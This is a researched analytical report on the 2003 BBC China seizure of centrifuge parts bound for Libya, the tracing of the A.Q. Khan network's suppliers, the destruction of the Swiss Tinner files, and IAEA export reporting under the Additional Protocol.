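According to HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand* (2003), US officials said that American and British intelligence agencies learned in late September 2003 that the ship was carrying centrifuge parts, but did not say how the agencies found out.

The best-supported explanation is that the agencies had informants. RUSI reports that Western intelligence had moles inside Khan's network by then. According to the arms control analyst Paul Kerr (2006), the journalist Ron Suskind reported that the CIA had recruited Urs Tinner and that Tinner told it about the shipment. If so, Tinner, who removed the evidence from SCOPE's files, also gave the CIA the information those files lacked. *Key U.S. Interdiction Initiative Claim Misrepresented* (Boese, 2005) reports that John Wolf, the US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation at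 the time, said the operation came out of earlier efforts to track the Khan network.

The agencies needed help to stop the ship without a confrontation, so US officials informed the German government and contacted the shipping company, which agreed to divert the vessel after it passed through the Suez Canal. The officials called both the government and the company "extremely cooperative". The company, BBC Chartering and Logistic, described the voyage as a regular container transport and said that visits from the secret service and the economics ministry had surprised it. Its managing director said it had agreed with the ministry not to reveal more. According to the Mail & Guardian, investigators cleared the company of suspicion.

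A US Navy ship escorted the BBC China to the Italian port of Taranto, according to the broadcaster DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* (2004). The BBC China arrived on 4 October, less than two days' sailing from Libya. By one account in RUSI's commentary, US and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload, and US military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse.

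Trade records probably helped at this last step, because a container number is a shipping record. Officials could use the numbers to pick five containers out of the cargo, but only because they already had reason to suspect them. SCOPE's own papers became useful only later. The Malaysian police started their investigation after CIA and MI6 officers visited them on 10 November.

### Would a routine export record have raised an alarm?

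The goods crossed borders three times on the way to Libya, and each journey could have created a record.

| Journey | Record | Why it raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium, from Singapore to SCOPE | Sales papers for 300 tons | The metal was not a controlled item, according to the police |
| Finished parts, from SCOPE to Dubai | Delivery notes and packing lists | SCOPE sought no export permit, and the papers gave a buyer in Dubai |
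| Finished parts, from Dubai towards Libya | The ship's manifest, a list of its cargo | The parts were not on it, according to US officials |

Only the third record could have linked the parts to Libya. The officials did not say whether the manifest omitted the containers or falsely described their contents. A false description seems more likely, because the shipping company treated the job as ordinary and someone identified the containers by number. In either case, a customs officer who read the manifest would have had no reason to stop the ship.

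Malaysian law did not control these components, so SCOPE did not need a licence to export them. Malaysia had also not yet signed the Additional Protocol, so it did not have to report such exports to the IAEA. A licensing requirement would have helped only if officials could recognise the parts. When the police showed photographs of the seized parts to Malaysia's nuclear licensing board, it replied that the parts "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components" and that nobody could determine their use without seeing more of the assembly. US and European officials, however, told reporters that the parts were highly sophisticated and had few uses other than enrichment.

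Malaysia wanted to clear SCOPE and the United States wanted to show that it had stopped a serious shipment, but both could have been sincere. An engineer who knows centrifuges and can measure a part may recognise it when a licensing official with a photograph cannot. An ordinary export form would have given officials even less to go on than the photographs, since it might have listed aluminium machine parts for a trading company in Dubai.

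An end-user certificate might not have helped either. According to the Taipei Times, SCOPE never asked what the parts were for and made no background checks on clients. It relied on a contract clause that protected it if the customer did something illegal. If SCOPE had asked, Tahir could have repeated the story he had already told its staff, that the parts were for the oil and gas industry in Dubai, and SCOPE would have had a false certificate on file as well as false addresses.

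The oddest features of the order would not have appeared on an export form. According to the police account in the Taipei Times, SCOPE built its factory to fill this one order. The factory manager said 15 contractors did the work and left when it was finished. The consultant erased the drawings and redirected a delivery. Each of these facts had an innocent explanation, but together they might have worried a cautious manufacturer. A rule that made sellers check new customers would have had a better chance of catching the order than a rule that only made them report exports. Even so, a SCOPE spokeswoman said after the seizure that the company would have no reason to refuse a similar order.

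### What the seizure missed

The police listed more than 25,000 parts of nine types from the five containers, including 2,208 casings. If each centrifuge needs one casing, that was enough casings for about a fifth of the machines Libya had ordered. The cargo contained none of the rotating parts, so Libya could not have built a working centrifuge from it alone.

US officials valued the cargo at tens of millions of dollars, but SCOPE's contract for all four consignments was worth $3.4 million. The network may have charged Libya far more than it paid SCOPE, the containers may have held goods from other suppliers, or officials may have overestimated the value.

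RUSI identifies the seized cargo as the fourth consignment from SCOPE. The first three had presumably reached Libya already, since L-2 parts began arriving there in large quantities in December 2002. IAEA inspectors saw L-2 parts still in unopened boxes in January 2004, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004).

That report also revealed that a container of L-2 parts had reached Libya in March 2004, three months after Libya renounced its weapons programme. The IAEA said the container had "escaped the attention" of the authorities that seized the BBC China. Libya told the Agency about it, and it was later shipped out of the country. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA* (2004), IAEA officials said it had been aboard the same ship as the other five containers. Nobody has publicly explained why it then took five months to complete a voyage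 of less than two days.

Sources also disagree about where the parts came from. The Mail & Guardian's *UK, US agents let nuclear parts slip past to Libya* (2004) says they came from Malaysia. The Business Recorder reported that an expert familiar with the IAEA's investigation told Reuters the parts had been assembled in Turkey and sent through Dubai. Dawn reported that diplomats also described Turkey as a source of parts for Libya.

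Tahir had told the Malaysian police something similar before the container arrived. He claimed that the BBC China had also been carrying a Turkish supplier's goods, and that nobody had stopped them. He described them as aluminium castings and a dynamo for a Libyan workshop, so they may not have been the L-2 parts. He also claimed that two weeks after the seizure he sent Libya electrical equipment from another Turkish supplier through Dubai. The police used both claims to question the American and British account of the operation, but cited no evidence beyond Tahir's word.

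If the missed container came from Turkey, that could explain why the authorities overlooked it. An informant at SCOPE would have known about SCOPE's boxes but not necessarily about another supplier's. Officials who unloaded only the containers on their list would have left the sixth aboard. They could have found it by opening every container addressed to Libya, but the stop would have been longer and less discreet.

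David Albright, a former UN weapons inspector, called the missed shipment an example of the "failure of export controls", according to Dawn. He was right that the parts should not have left the exporting country so easily. But the authorities had a second chance to stop the parts, because they had the ship in port and knew that it was carrying centrifuge parts.

The IAEA could not immediately use the seized goods to check what Libya had received because, the Mail & Guardian reported in February 2004, the United States had denied the agency access to them. Libyan officials later said that some of the centrifuge parts they had ordered had never arrived. A US State Department official saw three possibilities: Khan's suppliers had cheated Libya, the parts had gone back to the sender, or someone else had them. Inspectors would have needed the suppliers' records to tell which was true, because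 Libya knew only what it had ordered and what had reached it.

### Why Libya gave up its programme

Libya had been in secret talks with the United States and Britain for about six months when the authorities seized the cargo. On 19 December 2003 it announced that it would give up its nuclear, chemical and longer-range missile programmes.

US officials argued that the seizure sped up Libya's decision. Their best evidence is that before the seizure, Libya had not set a date for American and British experts to visit its weapons sites, and within two weeks the experts were there. One official said that Libya "saw how much we knew". RUSI similarly argues that the cargo was physical proof, so American and British negotiators could show what they knew without exposing all their informants. This left Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi less room to deny the programme.

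This is good evidence that the seizure affected the pace of the talks, but weaker evidence that it caused the decision. Libya had begun talking before the seizure, and the account of the delayed visit comes from officials who wanted credit for the operation. John Bolton, then a US under secretary of state, went further in September 2004 and said the seizure had played a "major, perhaps dispositive role".

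IAEA officials disputed the American account. According to the Mail & Guardian, they believed that Gaddafi had told the United States about the shipment himself to show good faith. If they were right, the seizure resulted from Libya's change of course and could not have caused it.

The case for a Libyan tip-off is weak, however. It rests on unnamed sources, and the IAEA had no part in the secret talks or the seizure. A tip-off also fits poorly with the missed container, since Libya could have mentioned all six, although it may not have known how the network had packed its order. An informant in the network would more simply explain how the agencies found the cargo. Both could be true, because Libya could have confirmed what the CIA already knew.

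The invasion of Iraq in March 2003, at about the time the talks began, is another possible cause. The U.S. Naval Institute (2004) lists it among the pressures on Gaddafi when he agreed to inspections. The timing is consistent with Gaddafi entering the talks out of fear, but also with his having already decided to seek a deal.

Sanctions and diplomacy may have mattered more than either the invasion or the seizure, because they gave Libya something to gain. The Mail & Guardian describes the December announcement as an exchange for "international rehabilitation", which a seizure could not have offered. Sanctions had also obstructed the programme. After Libya's 1991 deal with Khan, a UN embargo left equipment stuck in a Dubai warehouse, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Details told of Libya's nuclear bid*. But Libya still received centrifuges in 1997 and placed its largest order after 2000.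 This history is evidence that sanctions delayed the programme, but it does not show whether they persuaded Gaddafi to end it.

Libya was also giving up a programme that had achieved little. It had spent a great deal of money but, according to the IAEA, had no complete L-2 centrifuges apart from the two samples. By its own account, it had never put uranium into a centrifuge. RUSI mentions that some analysts attribute this to Libya's limited capacity to absorb the technology. Libya therefore had less to lose from a deal than a government with a working plant.

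These causes could all have contributed. The talks show that Libya was already open to a deal, and the seizure probably made it harder for Libya to leave the centrifuges out of one. Whether Libya would have disclosed them without the seizure is unknown. US officials said that the shipment had revealed an active nuclear programme and that Libya's continued interest in nuclear weapons had surprised Washington. Their account is hard to reconcile with reports that Western agencies had already penetrated Khan's network, though perhaps only a few officials knew what the informants had reported.

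### The Proliferation Security Initiative

In May 2003 President George W. Bush launched the Proliferation Security Initiative, under which governments cooperate to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related goods. It is voluntary and has no formal organisation. Members share information and train together, but the initiative gives them no new legal power to stop a ship.

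The Bush administration described the BBC China seizure as the most prominent success of the Proliferation Security Initiative. When US officials confirmed the seizure on 31 December 2003, they called it the first interception under the initiative. In February 2004 Condoleezza Rice, then national security adviser, said the initiative had "already proven its worth" by stopping the shipment.

Wolf disagreed, telling Boese in May 2005 that the operation was "separate" from the initiative. A foreign official familiar with the operation said it was "in the spirit of PSI, but it was not a PSI operation". Wolf was in charge of nonproliferation at the State Department at the time and otherwise supported the initiative, so he had no obvious reason to play down its part. Suskind's report about Tinner, if true, also supports Wolf's account, because recruiting an informant inside a smuggling network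 is ordinary intelligence work that would have started well before the seizure.

The administration then softened its claim. On 31 May 2005 Rice, by then secretary of state, said only that the initiative had provided the "framework for action". A State Department spokesman said that other efforts against Libya and Khan had contributed. Stephen Rademaker, an assistant secretary of state, argued that it was impossible to say whether an operation involving several members belonged to the initiative, and that any such success counted in its favour. By that standard, the initiative would get credit even for joint operations its members would have carried out without it.

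Germany and Italy were both members of the initiative, and their help was essential. But Germany had stopped suspect shipments before the initiative existed, and it could have made the same request to the shipping company in 2002. The initiative may have sped up the cooperation, since the governments had been discussing such operations for months. None of the officials Boese quoted gave a specific example of what it had contributed.

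Robert Joseph, a senior State Department official, repeated the claim in July 2006, after it had been corrected. He told an audience that the initiative had helped stop more than 30 shipments, and the one example he gave was the BBC China, according to the Arms Control Association. A critic writing for the association objected that nobody could judge such totals without knowing how many shipments governments had stopped before 2003. A higher number could also mean that smugglers were sending more goods.

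## Tracing the Khan network's suppliers after Libya

After Libya renounced its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003, inspectors could trace the equipment in its warehouses back to the firms that had supplied it. Unlike Iraq, Libya gave the IAEA prompt access to every site it asked to see. But Libya's first account of the programme covered more than 20 years in four pages, and Libya often had no documents to support it.

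The IAEA followed up on this account in a series of reports, including *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (May 2004), an update that August and a final overview in September 2008. By May 2004 it had concluded that nearly all of Libya's nuclear technology came from abroad, often through middlemen. To fully verify Libya's account, it had to investigate these foreign sources, so it began contacting companies and governments.

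### What outside evidence confirmed

Libya's oldest purchases were the easiest to check. The country said it had imported 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore, from Niger between 1978 and 1981. Documents from the two producers confirmed the total, and inspectors counted 6,367 drums in storage, the number Libya had declared. As with Iraq's Scuds, these records could not rule out another seller, and the IAEA had only Libya's statement that there was none.

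Purchases from Khan's network were harder to confirm. The table summarises several of the IAEA's findings. Uranium hexafluoride is the compound that centrifuges enrich.

| Libya's account | Evidence from outside Libya | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,263 tonnes of yellowcake, 1978–1981 | Producers' documents | Confirmed |
| Two sample L-2 centrifuges, 2000 | Officials in the supplier's country | Confirmed |
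| Parts for 10,000 more L-2s, from 2002 | Interviews with network members, payment and shipping information | "Consistent" |
| A 1991 deal for L-1 technology | Interviews, shipping papers, manufacturers' messages | "Not inconsistent" |
| About 2 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride, 2000–2001 | Interviews, evidence of the transport route | "Not inconsistent", origin unknown |
| About 16 kg of other uranium compounds, 2002 | A foreign government's statement that the labels were false | Origin unknown |

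The IAEA used "consistent" when Libya's account agreed with itself and with everything the Agency knew, and "not inconsistent" when the Agency had too little information to confirm the account but no credible information against it. Its overall verdict on the nuclear programme was "not inconsistent", even though Libya had cooperated for almost five years.

Libya's 2003 account did not mention any contact with the network before 1995. In early 2007, people involved in the network told the IAEA about earlier dealings, and Libya then described its 1984 meeting with Khan and the talks that led to the 1991 deal. It is unclear whether Libya had hidden these contacts or its officials had simply left them out of a short summary. Either way, a buyer that wanted to cooperate had given an incomplete declaration, and inspectors learned this from the sellers.

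Some suppliers knew very little about their customers. Libya had microfiches with designs for four nuclear facilities, including a plant to separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The IAEA identified some of the engineering companies involved and interviewed engineers who had worked on the designs in 1986. The engineers had known that the work was secret and that the facilities had to suit a hot, dry climate, but not who the client was. A government told the IAEA that it had issued no licence to export such technology to Libya. Gaps in the numbering of the microfiche boxes suggested that some were missing, but Libya said it had received no others.

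Investigators could not trace some other supplies because the papers were false or missing. Libya had no bills or shipping documents for the 16 kg of uranium compounds, which it had bought as laboratory standards. Most of the bottles were labeled as something other than uranium, and none of the labels gave the manufacturer's address. In 2005 Libya named the supplier, but the authorities in the country where the company claimed to be based said the labels were false.

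The IAEA compared impurities in Libya's uranium hexafluoride with historical databases and found no match. RUSI says North Korea supplied Libya with nuclear material through Khan's network. Libya denied buying any from North Korea, according to diplomats cited by the Business Recorder. The IAEA had not confirmed the uranium hexafluoride's origin by 2008.

### One metal supplier's paperwork

The IAEA's reports on Libya did not name the network's commercial suppliers. In 2004 the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, obtained hundreds of documents from Bikar Metal Asia, the Singapore company that sold aluminium to SCOPE, the Malaysian factory behind the BBC China cargo. Its *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) reproduces a few. The metal came as partly machined tubes and rods, ready for a workshop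 to cut into finished parts.

| Date | Document | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| October 2001 | Fax from Bikar Metal Asia to its German parent | A request for urgent delivery |
| November 2001 | Delivery note | Metal that SCOPE's predecessor bought and had sent to a company in Switzerland |
| February 2002 | Invoice to SCOPE | Part of an aluminium order |
| About March 2002 | Fax from SCOPE to Bikar | Cover sheet for 15 drawings, showing that many tubes were of poor quality |
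| Early March 2002 | Fax from Bikar to a Swiss broker | A request for a discount because about 20 per cent of the tubes delivered were poor |
| June 2002 | Invoice to Urs Tinner at SCOPE | Metal for several L-2 parts and high-strength tubes for L-1 rotors |

The November 2001 order can be traced to a finished part in Libya. The Swiss company machined the metal into motor housings, and another part of the network put motors into them in Turkey. Dawn, summarising another report by the Institute, says that Turkish workshops sent such goods to Dubai on false end-user certificates. The network then repackaged them for Libya, which later handed over a finished housing. Each firm would have had a record of its own stage, but the metal seller's file would have ended with a delivery to Switzerland.

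Bikar's staff could have noticed that a Malaysian customer wanted metal sent to Europe. They could also have found the high-strength tubes on international control lists, and such tubes usually need an export licence. Malaysian police had said the aluminium was not controlled, but they may have meant only the metal for SCOPE's own parts, since a different company nearby made the rotor tubes.

The rest of the order would have looked more ordinary. A precision engineering firm has good reason to reject faulty tubes, and any factory running short might need an urgent delivery. The Institute could match each piece of metal to a centrifuge part because it knew the designs and what Libya had bought. Bikar's paperwork recorded shapes, sizes and quantities, and the published selection contains no sign that its staff knew about Libya. Asking SCOPE's staff would probably not have helped, because they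 believed the oil and gas story.

Investigators could learn more from these papers by combining them with other evidence. For instance, Libya had received most of the components for 200 additional L-1s from Pakistan, but no aluminium rotors. The June 2002 invoice helps explain where the network planned to get them.

A complete set of delivery notes would also give the maximum number of casings SCOPE could have made from one type of tube, including those that had already left for Dubai. SCOPE cut each of these tubes into two casings, so the 2,208 casings seized from the BBC China would have needed 1,104 tubes. Rejected tubes would lower the maximum, but a second metal supplier would raise it.

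The documents also cast doubt on the police account that SCOPE hired Tinner in April 2002, because the November 2001 delivery note names him as the contact at SCOPE's predecessor. The Institute used the papers to assess when Tinner began working for the CIA. It argued that his concern for quality in March 2002 suggested he still wanted the parts to work. This evidence is weak, because an informant might also have rejected bad metal to avoid suspicion.

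### A factory near Johannesburg

US investigators found a specialised lathe in Libya that led them to South Africa. According to the Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network*, shipping records showed that Gulf Technical Industries in Dubai had sent the lathe to Tradefin, an engineering company near Johannesburg, in late 2000. Tradefin was supposed to make centrifuge rotors with it, but its owner's lawyer said the necessary steel was not available in South Africa. The company returned the lathe in December 2001.

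In December 2003 the United States asked South Africa to investigate Tradefin. At first, police could confirm only that the company had imported the lathe and sent it back. On 1 September 2004 they raided the factory and found 11 freight containers holding a two-storey system of pipes, pumps and valves, designed to feed uranium hexafluoride into 1,000 centrifuges and collect the enriched product. South Africa's counter-proliferation director estimated that the system weighed 200 tons and was worth about $33 million.

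Tradefin had built and tested this equipment but was still waiting for shipping instructions, so the equipment had not left the country and could not have appeared in export records. The company had imported instruments for the project, but a customs file would have listed them separately, without describing the system they were for. Investigators learned the factory's name from the records of the lathe, which was only a small part of the deal.

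Libya may have provided another lead. The IAEA reported in May 2004 that Libyan engineers had studied supporting equipment for their L-2 centrifuges in another African country. That country may have been South Africa, the only African country on the IAEA's later list of places where the network had obtained goods. The Los Angeles Times reported that two visitors who said they were Egyptian had spent a week inspecting the South African system in May 2003. But that system was for 1,000 centrifuges and the IAEA described equipment for 10,000, so it may have been only part of what the Libyans saw.

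Tradefin's owner, Johan Meyer, admitted knowing that the system was for a nuclear plant, but his lawyer said he had not known that the customer was Libya. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges against Meyer in return for evidence. Gerhard Wisser, the businessman who had brought him the contract, told German police that Meyer had been alarmed to find that a payment in 2003 came from Libya. In late 2004 Wisser and a colleague, who were also charged, maintained that they had thought the system was for purifying water.

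Investigators were lucky that the evidence survived. Wisser said he had urged Meyer to melt down the equipment and burn the drawings. Meyer refused, partly because he regarded the system as a work of art, according to his lawyer. Police found the drawings in trunks, along with a videotape of Khan's laboratory in Pakistan.

### Limited access to Khan

Khan would have been the most valuable witness, but investigators could not question him directly. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, pardoned him immediately after his televised confession in early 2004. The Los Angeles Times reported later that year that neither the IAEA nor the United States had been allowed to interview him. Khan died in 2021.

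Pakistan did help with other parts of the investigation. Inspectors had found traces of enriched uranium on equipment in Libya, which could have meant Libya had enriched uranium itself. The IAEA wanted to take its own samples where the contamination might have originated. In May 2005 Pakistan sent the agency centrifuge components to test. The results, together with other samples and information from Pakistan, supported Libya's explanation that the uranium was already on the equipment when it arrived.

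The IAEA said in August 2004 that legal proceedings were slowing its enquiries abroad. Prosecutors can seize files and compel witnesses, which the Agency cannot do, but suspects facing trial have reason to stay silent. According to the Institute for Science and International Security (2008), the Tinner family refused to help Swiss authorities find digital copies of nuclear weapon designs.

### The Swiss files

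Swiss police had seized files from Urs Tinner, his brother Marco and their father Friedrich, including nuclear weapon plans obtained through Khan's network. On 14 November 2007 the Federal Council, Switzerland's cabinet, ordered the destruction of everything police had seized in the case. The government said it wanted to keep the plans out of the wrong hands, according to the Swiss Parliament's *Fall Tinner* (2009).

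A set of copies survived the order. In 2006 police had copied their final report and 39 binders of supporting documents for the federal prosecutor's office, which archived them and forgot about them. A prosecutor found them in December 2008. The Swiss Parliament's *Jahresbericht 2009* (2010), an annual oversight report, describes the dispute that followed between the government, the courts and a parliamentary oversight delegation.

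The Swiss government hoped that the IAEA would take the most sensitive papers, but the Agency declined. In June 2009 it advised that a state without nuclear weapons should not, in principle, hold weapons documents, though the state's reason for obtaining them mattered. It recommended strict limits on access and said that destroying the documents was the safest course once they had served their purpose. International law did not prevent Switzerland from keeping the papers on uranium enrichment.

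Two weeks later the government decided to destroy the weapons plans before the trial and replace each page with a description. The courts could read the enrichment papers but not copy them. The Federal Criminal Court objected that descriptions might not be enough for a proper trial. The parliamentary delegation thought that the IAEA's advice allowed Switzerland to keep the plans until the case ended, and that a sovereign state could surely protect fewer than a hundred pages. Deutsche Welle reported that police with a court order seized a safe containing the key to the documents in July, but the government said the order had no effect.

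The government's concern about the plans was reasonable, but it did not justify destroying all the other evidence in 2007. The delegation concluded that officials could have separated the plans and stored them safely. Destroying the Swiss copies also left any digital copies elsewhere in place.

American pressure may have contributed to the destruction of the files. Physics Today's *Swiss nuclear proliferation smuggling case had CIA link* (2008) summarises a New York Times report in which former Bush administration officials said that the United States had urged the destruction mainly to hide the Tinners' relationship with the CIA. Christoph Blocher, justice minister in 2007, later said that the Americans had wanted the files and he had refused to hand them over, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss man secretly helped CIA in nuclear sting*. The accounts differ on what the Americans requested,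 but both suggest that they did not want the files to stay in Switzerland. In August 2007 the Swiss government also refused to authorise prosecutions of the Tinners and American intelligence officers for illegal intelligence work.

The case ended in September 2012 with a plea bargain. The Federal Criminal Court gave Friedrich Tinner a suspended two-year sentence, and sentenced his sons Urs and Marco to 50 and 41 months for violating export law. Both had already spent enough time in detention to avoid returning to prison. Once the judgments were final, officials destroyed the remaining copies under IAEA supervision, except for a few enrichment papers that the Agency had requested, according to Swissinfo's *Authorities destroy copies of Tinner files*.

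The destruction probably harmed the courts and the public record more than it harmed the IAEA, whose experts had examined at least some of the files beforehand. It also let Khan claim in May 2008 that the lost documents would have gone "a long way" towards proving his innocence, according to the Arms Control Association's *Swiss Destroy Key A.Q. Khan Evidence*. Outsiders could no longer check that claim against the originals.

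### Comparing Libya's purchases with Iran's

Khan's network had also sold centrifuge technology to Iran, so evidence about one customer could help inspectors check the other. The IAEA compared Libya's drawings of the L-1 and L-2 centrifuges with Iran's P-1 and P-2 designs, and with P-1 parts its inspectors had seen in Iran. It found that they shared a number of features.

In February 2004 diplomats told Reuters that inspectors had found undeclared centrifuge designs in Iran, based on a European model called the G2. Arab News' *New Iranian Nuke Secrets Revealed* (2004), which carried the story, reported that the find raised doubts about Iran's cooperation with the IAEA. One diplomat said of Iran and Libya, "They bought the same stuff from the same people." Libya had given inspectors an L-2 drawing the previous month, which could have prompted them to look for similar drawings in Iran, although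 the diplomats did not say so.

The IAEA also used evidence from Iran to check Libya's account. Iranian scientists told the Agency that they had seen the part of Libya's 1991 order that was stuck in Dubai because of the embargo, and that they had received some of it. If the network had kept a record of Libya's order, the record could have been right about the sale but wrong about who ended up with the goods. Inspectors who relied on it alone for a material balance might have searched Libya for equipment that was in Iran.

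Other evidence showed what the network could have sold, but not whether anyone had bought it. The IAEA found that members of the network had documents on making nuclear weapons parts, and that these documents were more up to date than a related one found in Iran. This was a reason to ask Iran whether it had received more documents, but not evidence that it had.

### Collecting records of suspicious enquiries

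According to *Unfair Trade* (Tarvainen, 2009), the IAEA had detected weak signs of undeclared nuclear activity in Libya before December 2003 but could not tell whether they mattered. In November 2004 the Agency set up a Nuclear Trade and Technology Analysis Unit, which Matti Tarvainen headed. The unit brought together the Agency's information on procurement networks, looked for unknown networks and helped inspectors evaluate individual states. It also kept a long-term record so that inspectors could recognise a name or a purchasing pattern years later.

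In 2006 the IAEA began asking governments and companies for additional trade information, on the assumption that a state with a hidden nuclear programme has to buy some goods on the open market and will leave traces there. Governments can report export licences they refused and enquiries that companies received but did not fulfil. Like the failed Iraqi orders that UNSCOM heard about from potential suppliers, these never appear in customs records.

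Participation is voluntary. The IAEA's secretariat had proposed that its Board of Governors ask all member states for this kind of information, but the committee considering the proposal could not agree on a recommendation. By the end of 2007 the IAEA had contacted about 20 states. Tarvainen wrote that several were providing information, but did not name them. The IAEA also did not regularly receive the export refusals that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an association of exporting countries, reported to one another.

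A company that refuses an order may still have reasons not to report it, such as protecting a customer's privacy or avoiding attention from its own government. The IAEA promises participants strict confidentiality, as UN inspectors in Iraq did, so outsiders cannot judge the results. Tarvainen gave no example of a hidden programme or network that the reports had exposed.

The programme also depends on companies being suspicious. SCOPE saw nothing wrong with its order, so it would have had nothing to report. But the network may have approached other firms before finding one that would accept. Somebody presumably asked a steel company about the rotor steel that Tradefin could not obtain in South Africa. The company's note of that enquiry could have helped the IAEA, especially if companies in other countries had received similar requests.

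There is some evidence that the IAEA's work on trade data continued. Britain helped the Agency improve its analysis of such data between 2016 and 2021, according to the UK government's *UK Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards*. The current state of voluntary reporting is less clear. *Viewpoint* (Madden, 2026), an IAEA evaluator's account of how the nuclear industry supports inspections, focuses on designing plants that are easier to inspect and does not mention suspicious enquiries. That does not mean the programme has ended, because Madden was writing mainly for companies that build and run nuclear plants, and sellers of metal, pumps and machine tools are more likely to receive the enquiries that the trade analysts need.

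## Export reports under the IAEA's Additional Protocol

While companies can choose whether to tell the IAEA about suspicious enquiries, a state with the Additional Protocol in force must report its exports of certain nuclear equipment to the Agency. The IAEA's member states agreed on the Protocol because of what inspectors had found in Iraq. But few of the states that supplied Khan's network were bound by it when the network was equipping Libya.

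### Why the IAEA wanted export reports

Before the Gulf War, the IAEA could already compare a seller's report of a nuclear material transfer with the buyer's. States under comprehensive safeguards agreements, which cover all their peaceful nuclear activities, reported their imports and exports of uranium and plutonium. In 1974 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union also promised to report their nuclear material exports.

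The IAEA had no such system for equipment. A party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty could export specialised nuclear equipment to a state without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards would apply to the material processed in it. But the exporter needed only the importing government's assurance that they would, and did not have to tell the Agency, according to *Updating the Annexes to the IAEA Additional Protocol* (2023), by Mark Goodman of the US State Department and Warren Stern of Brookhaven National Laboratory.

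The inspections in Iraq showed how much equipment a secret programme could import. In February 1992 the IAEA's secretariat proposed requiring states to report nuclear exports and having the Agency verify the reports. By June it had dropped the verification proposal. The Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the Agency, would not make reporting compulsory and in February 1993 approved a voluntary scheme instead.

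Later that year the IAEA began a wider review of its safeguards. *Reflecting on the Annexes to the Model Additional Protocol* (Mayhew, 2022), a study for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, explains that the review separated measures the IAEA could introduce under its existing powers from those that needed new legal authority. A committee of the Board negotiated the measures that needed new authority, and on 15 May 1997 the Board approved the result as the Model Additional Protocol, which included compulsory export reports.

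Each state decides whether to conclude an Additional Protocol. The system for notifying exports to Iraq bound every state, but it covered only one buyer.

### What an exporting state reports

Article 2.a.(ix) of the Protocol requires a state to report every export of specified equipment, which means the equipment listed in Annex II, and of certain non-nuclear materials, such as graphite for reactors. The state must give four facts about each export:

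- the identity of the goods
- the quantity
- where the buyer intends to use them in the receiving state
- the date of export.

The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) suggest adding details such as dimensions, serial numbers and the manufacturer's address. On one sample form, the fictional state of Ruritania reports three lasers by serial number, with the name and address of the company that will use them. Inspectors could use these serial numbers much as UNSCOM used the engine numbers of Iraq's missiles. But the guidelines are only advice, so a state could legally provide less.

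The reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter. A state with no exports must still send a form marked "Nothing to declare", which lets the Agency tell it from a state that forgot to report. The Agency cannot tell either of them from a state that hid a sale or never learned of it.

A government can only report what its exporters tell it or what its own officials find out. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, said in 1997 that states would need some kind of export control just to know which goods were leaving the country. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's export rule requires licensed exporters to report shipments of Annex II goods by the 15th of the month after each quarter ends, on forms the Commission shares with the Commerce Department. The government then has about six weeks to prepare its report to the IAEA.

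The importing state has to confirm a particular import only if the IAEA asks, and it then has 60 days to answer. If goods left on 1 January, the exporter's report would be due on 30 May and the importer's confirmation at the end of July at the earliest. Unlike the notices for Iraq, these reports come too late for inspectors to prepare for a delivery, but they can help the Agency check whether a state's account of its nuclear activities is complete.

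### When the reports do not match

The IAEA compares each export report with the importing state's declared nuclear programme. If a state imported parts for an enrichment plant but had declared no such plant, the Agency would have a reason to ask questions.

When the IAEA asks an importing state to confirm a shipment, it tells the state who exported the goods, what they were, how many there were and where the buyer was supposed to use them. The importer answers with the date of arrival or with "not received". This procedure is efficient, but it tells a dishonest importer exactly what the IAEA knows. Iraq's officials tried to find that out so that they could admit only that much.

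If the importing state answers "not received," the exporter's customer might have given a false address, a broker might have diverted the goods, or the importing state might be lying. The IAEA can write to either state for more detail, and can then formally raise the inconsistency. If letters do not resolve it, the Agency can ask to visit, which the Protocol calls complementary access.

According to a 2020 summary by the US Department of Energy, inspectors must give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site. The IAEA must first give the state a chance to clarify the matter. The state may restrict what inspectors see to protect sensitive information, but not in ways that prevent them from settling the question. The IAEA guidelines ask importing states to give a location specific enough for inspectors to visit.

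The Agency's analysts also look for unreported exports. Goodman and Stern give the example of a nuclear-related export that appears in public trade data but not in the exporting state's report. This comparison works only if the trade data are detailed enough. Centrifuge casings described as aluminium machine parts would be hard to find.

### What the annexes list and leave out

Annex II covers reactors and their equipment, non-nuclear materials for reactors, and plants that make nuclear fuel, enrich uranium, convert it into other compounds, reprocess spent fuel or produce heavy water. Most entries apply only to goods "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. For example, the list includes vessels designed to hold a reactor core but not ordinary metal vessels.

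This wording spares governments from reporting large amounts of ordinary trade. But it makes the duty to report depend on what an item was designed for, which may not be obvious from the item itself, as Malaysia's licensing board found with the BBC China parts.

Annex I covers 15 activities, most of which involve making equipment or materials. They include making centrifuge rotor tubes, assembling centrifuges, making nuclear-grade graphite and building hot cells, which are shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. In its first declaration under the Protocol, a state must describe the scale of operations at each location, and it must update the description every year.

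Annex I covers some domestic production, which foreign suppliers' records cannot show. A state that made its own rotor tubes would have to declare the workshop under Annex I, but Annex II would apply to the tubes only if the state exported them. UNSCOM could have used this kind of declaration when it tried to count the missile engines Iraq had built. A state could still leave a secret workshop out of its declaration, as Iraq left out much of its weapons production.

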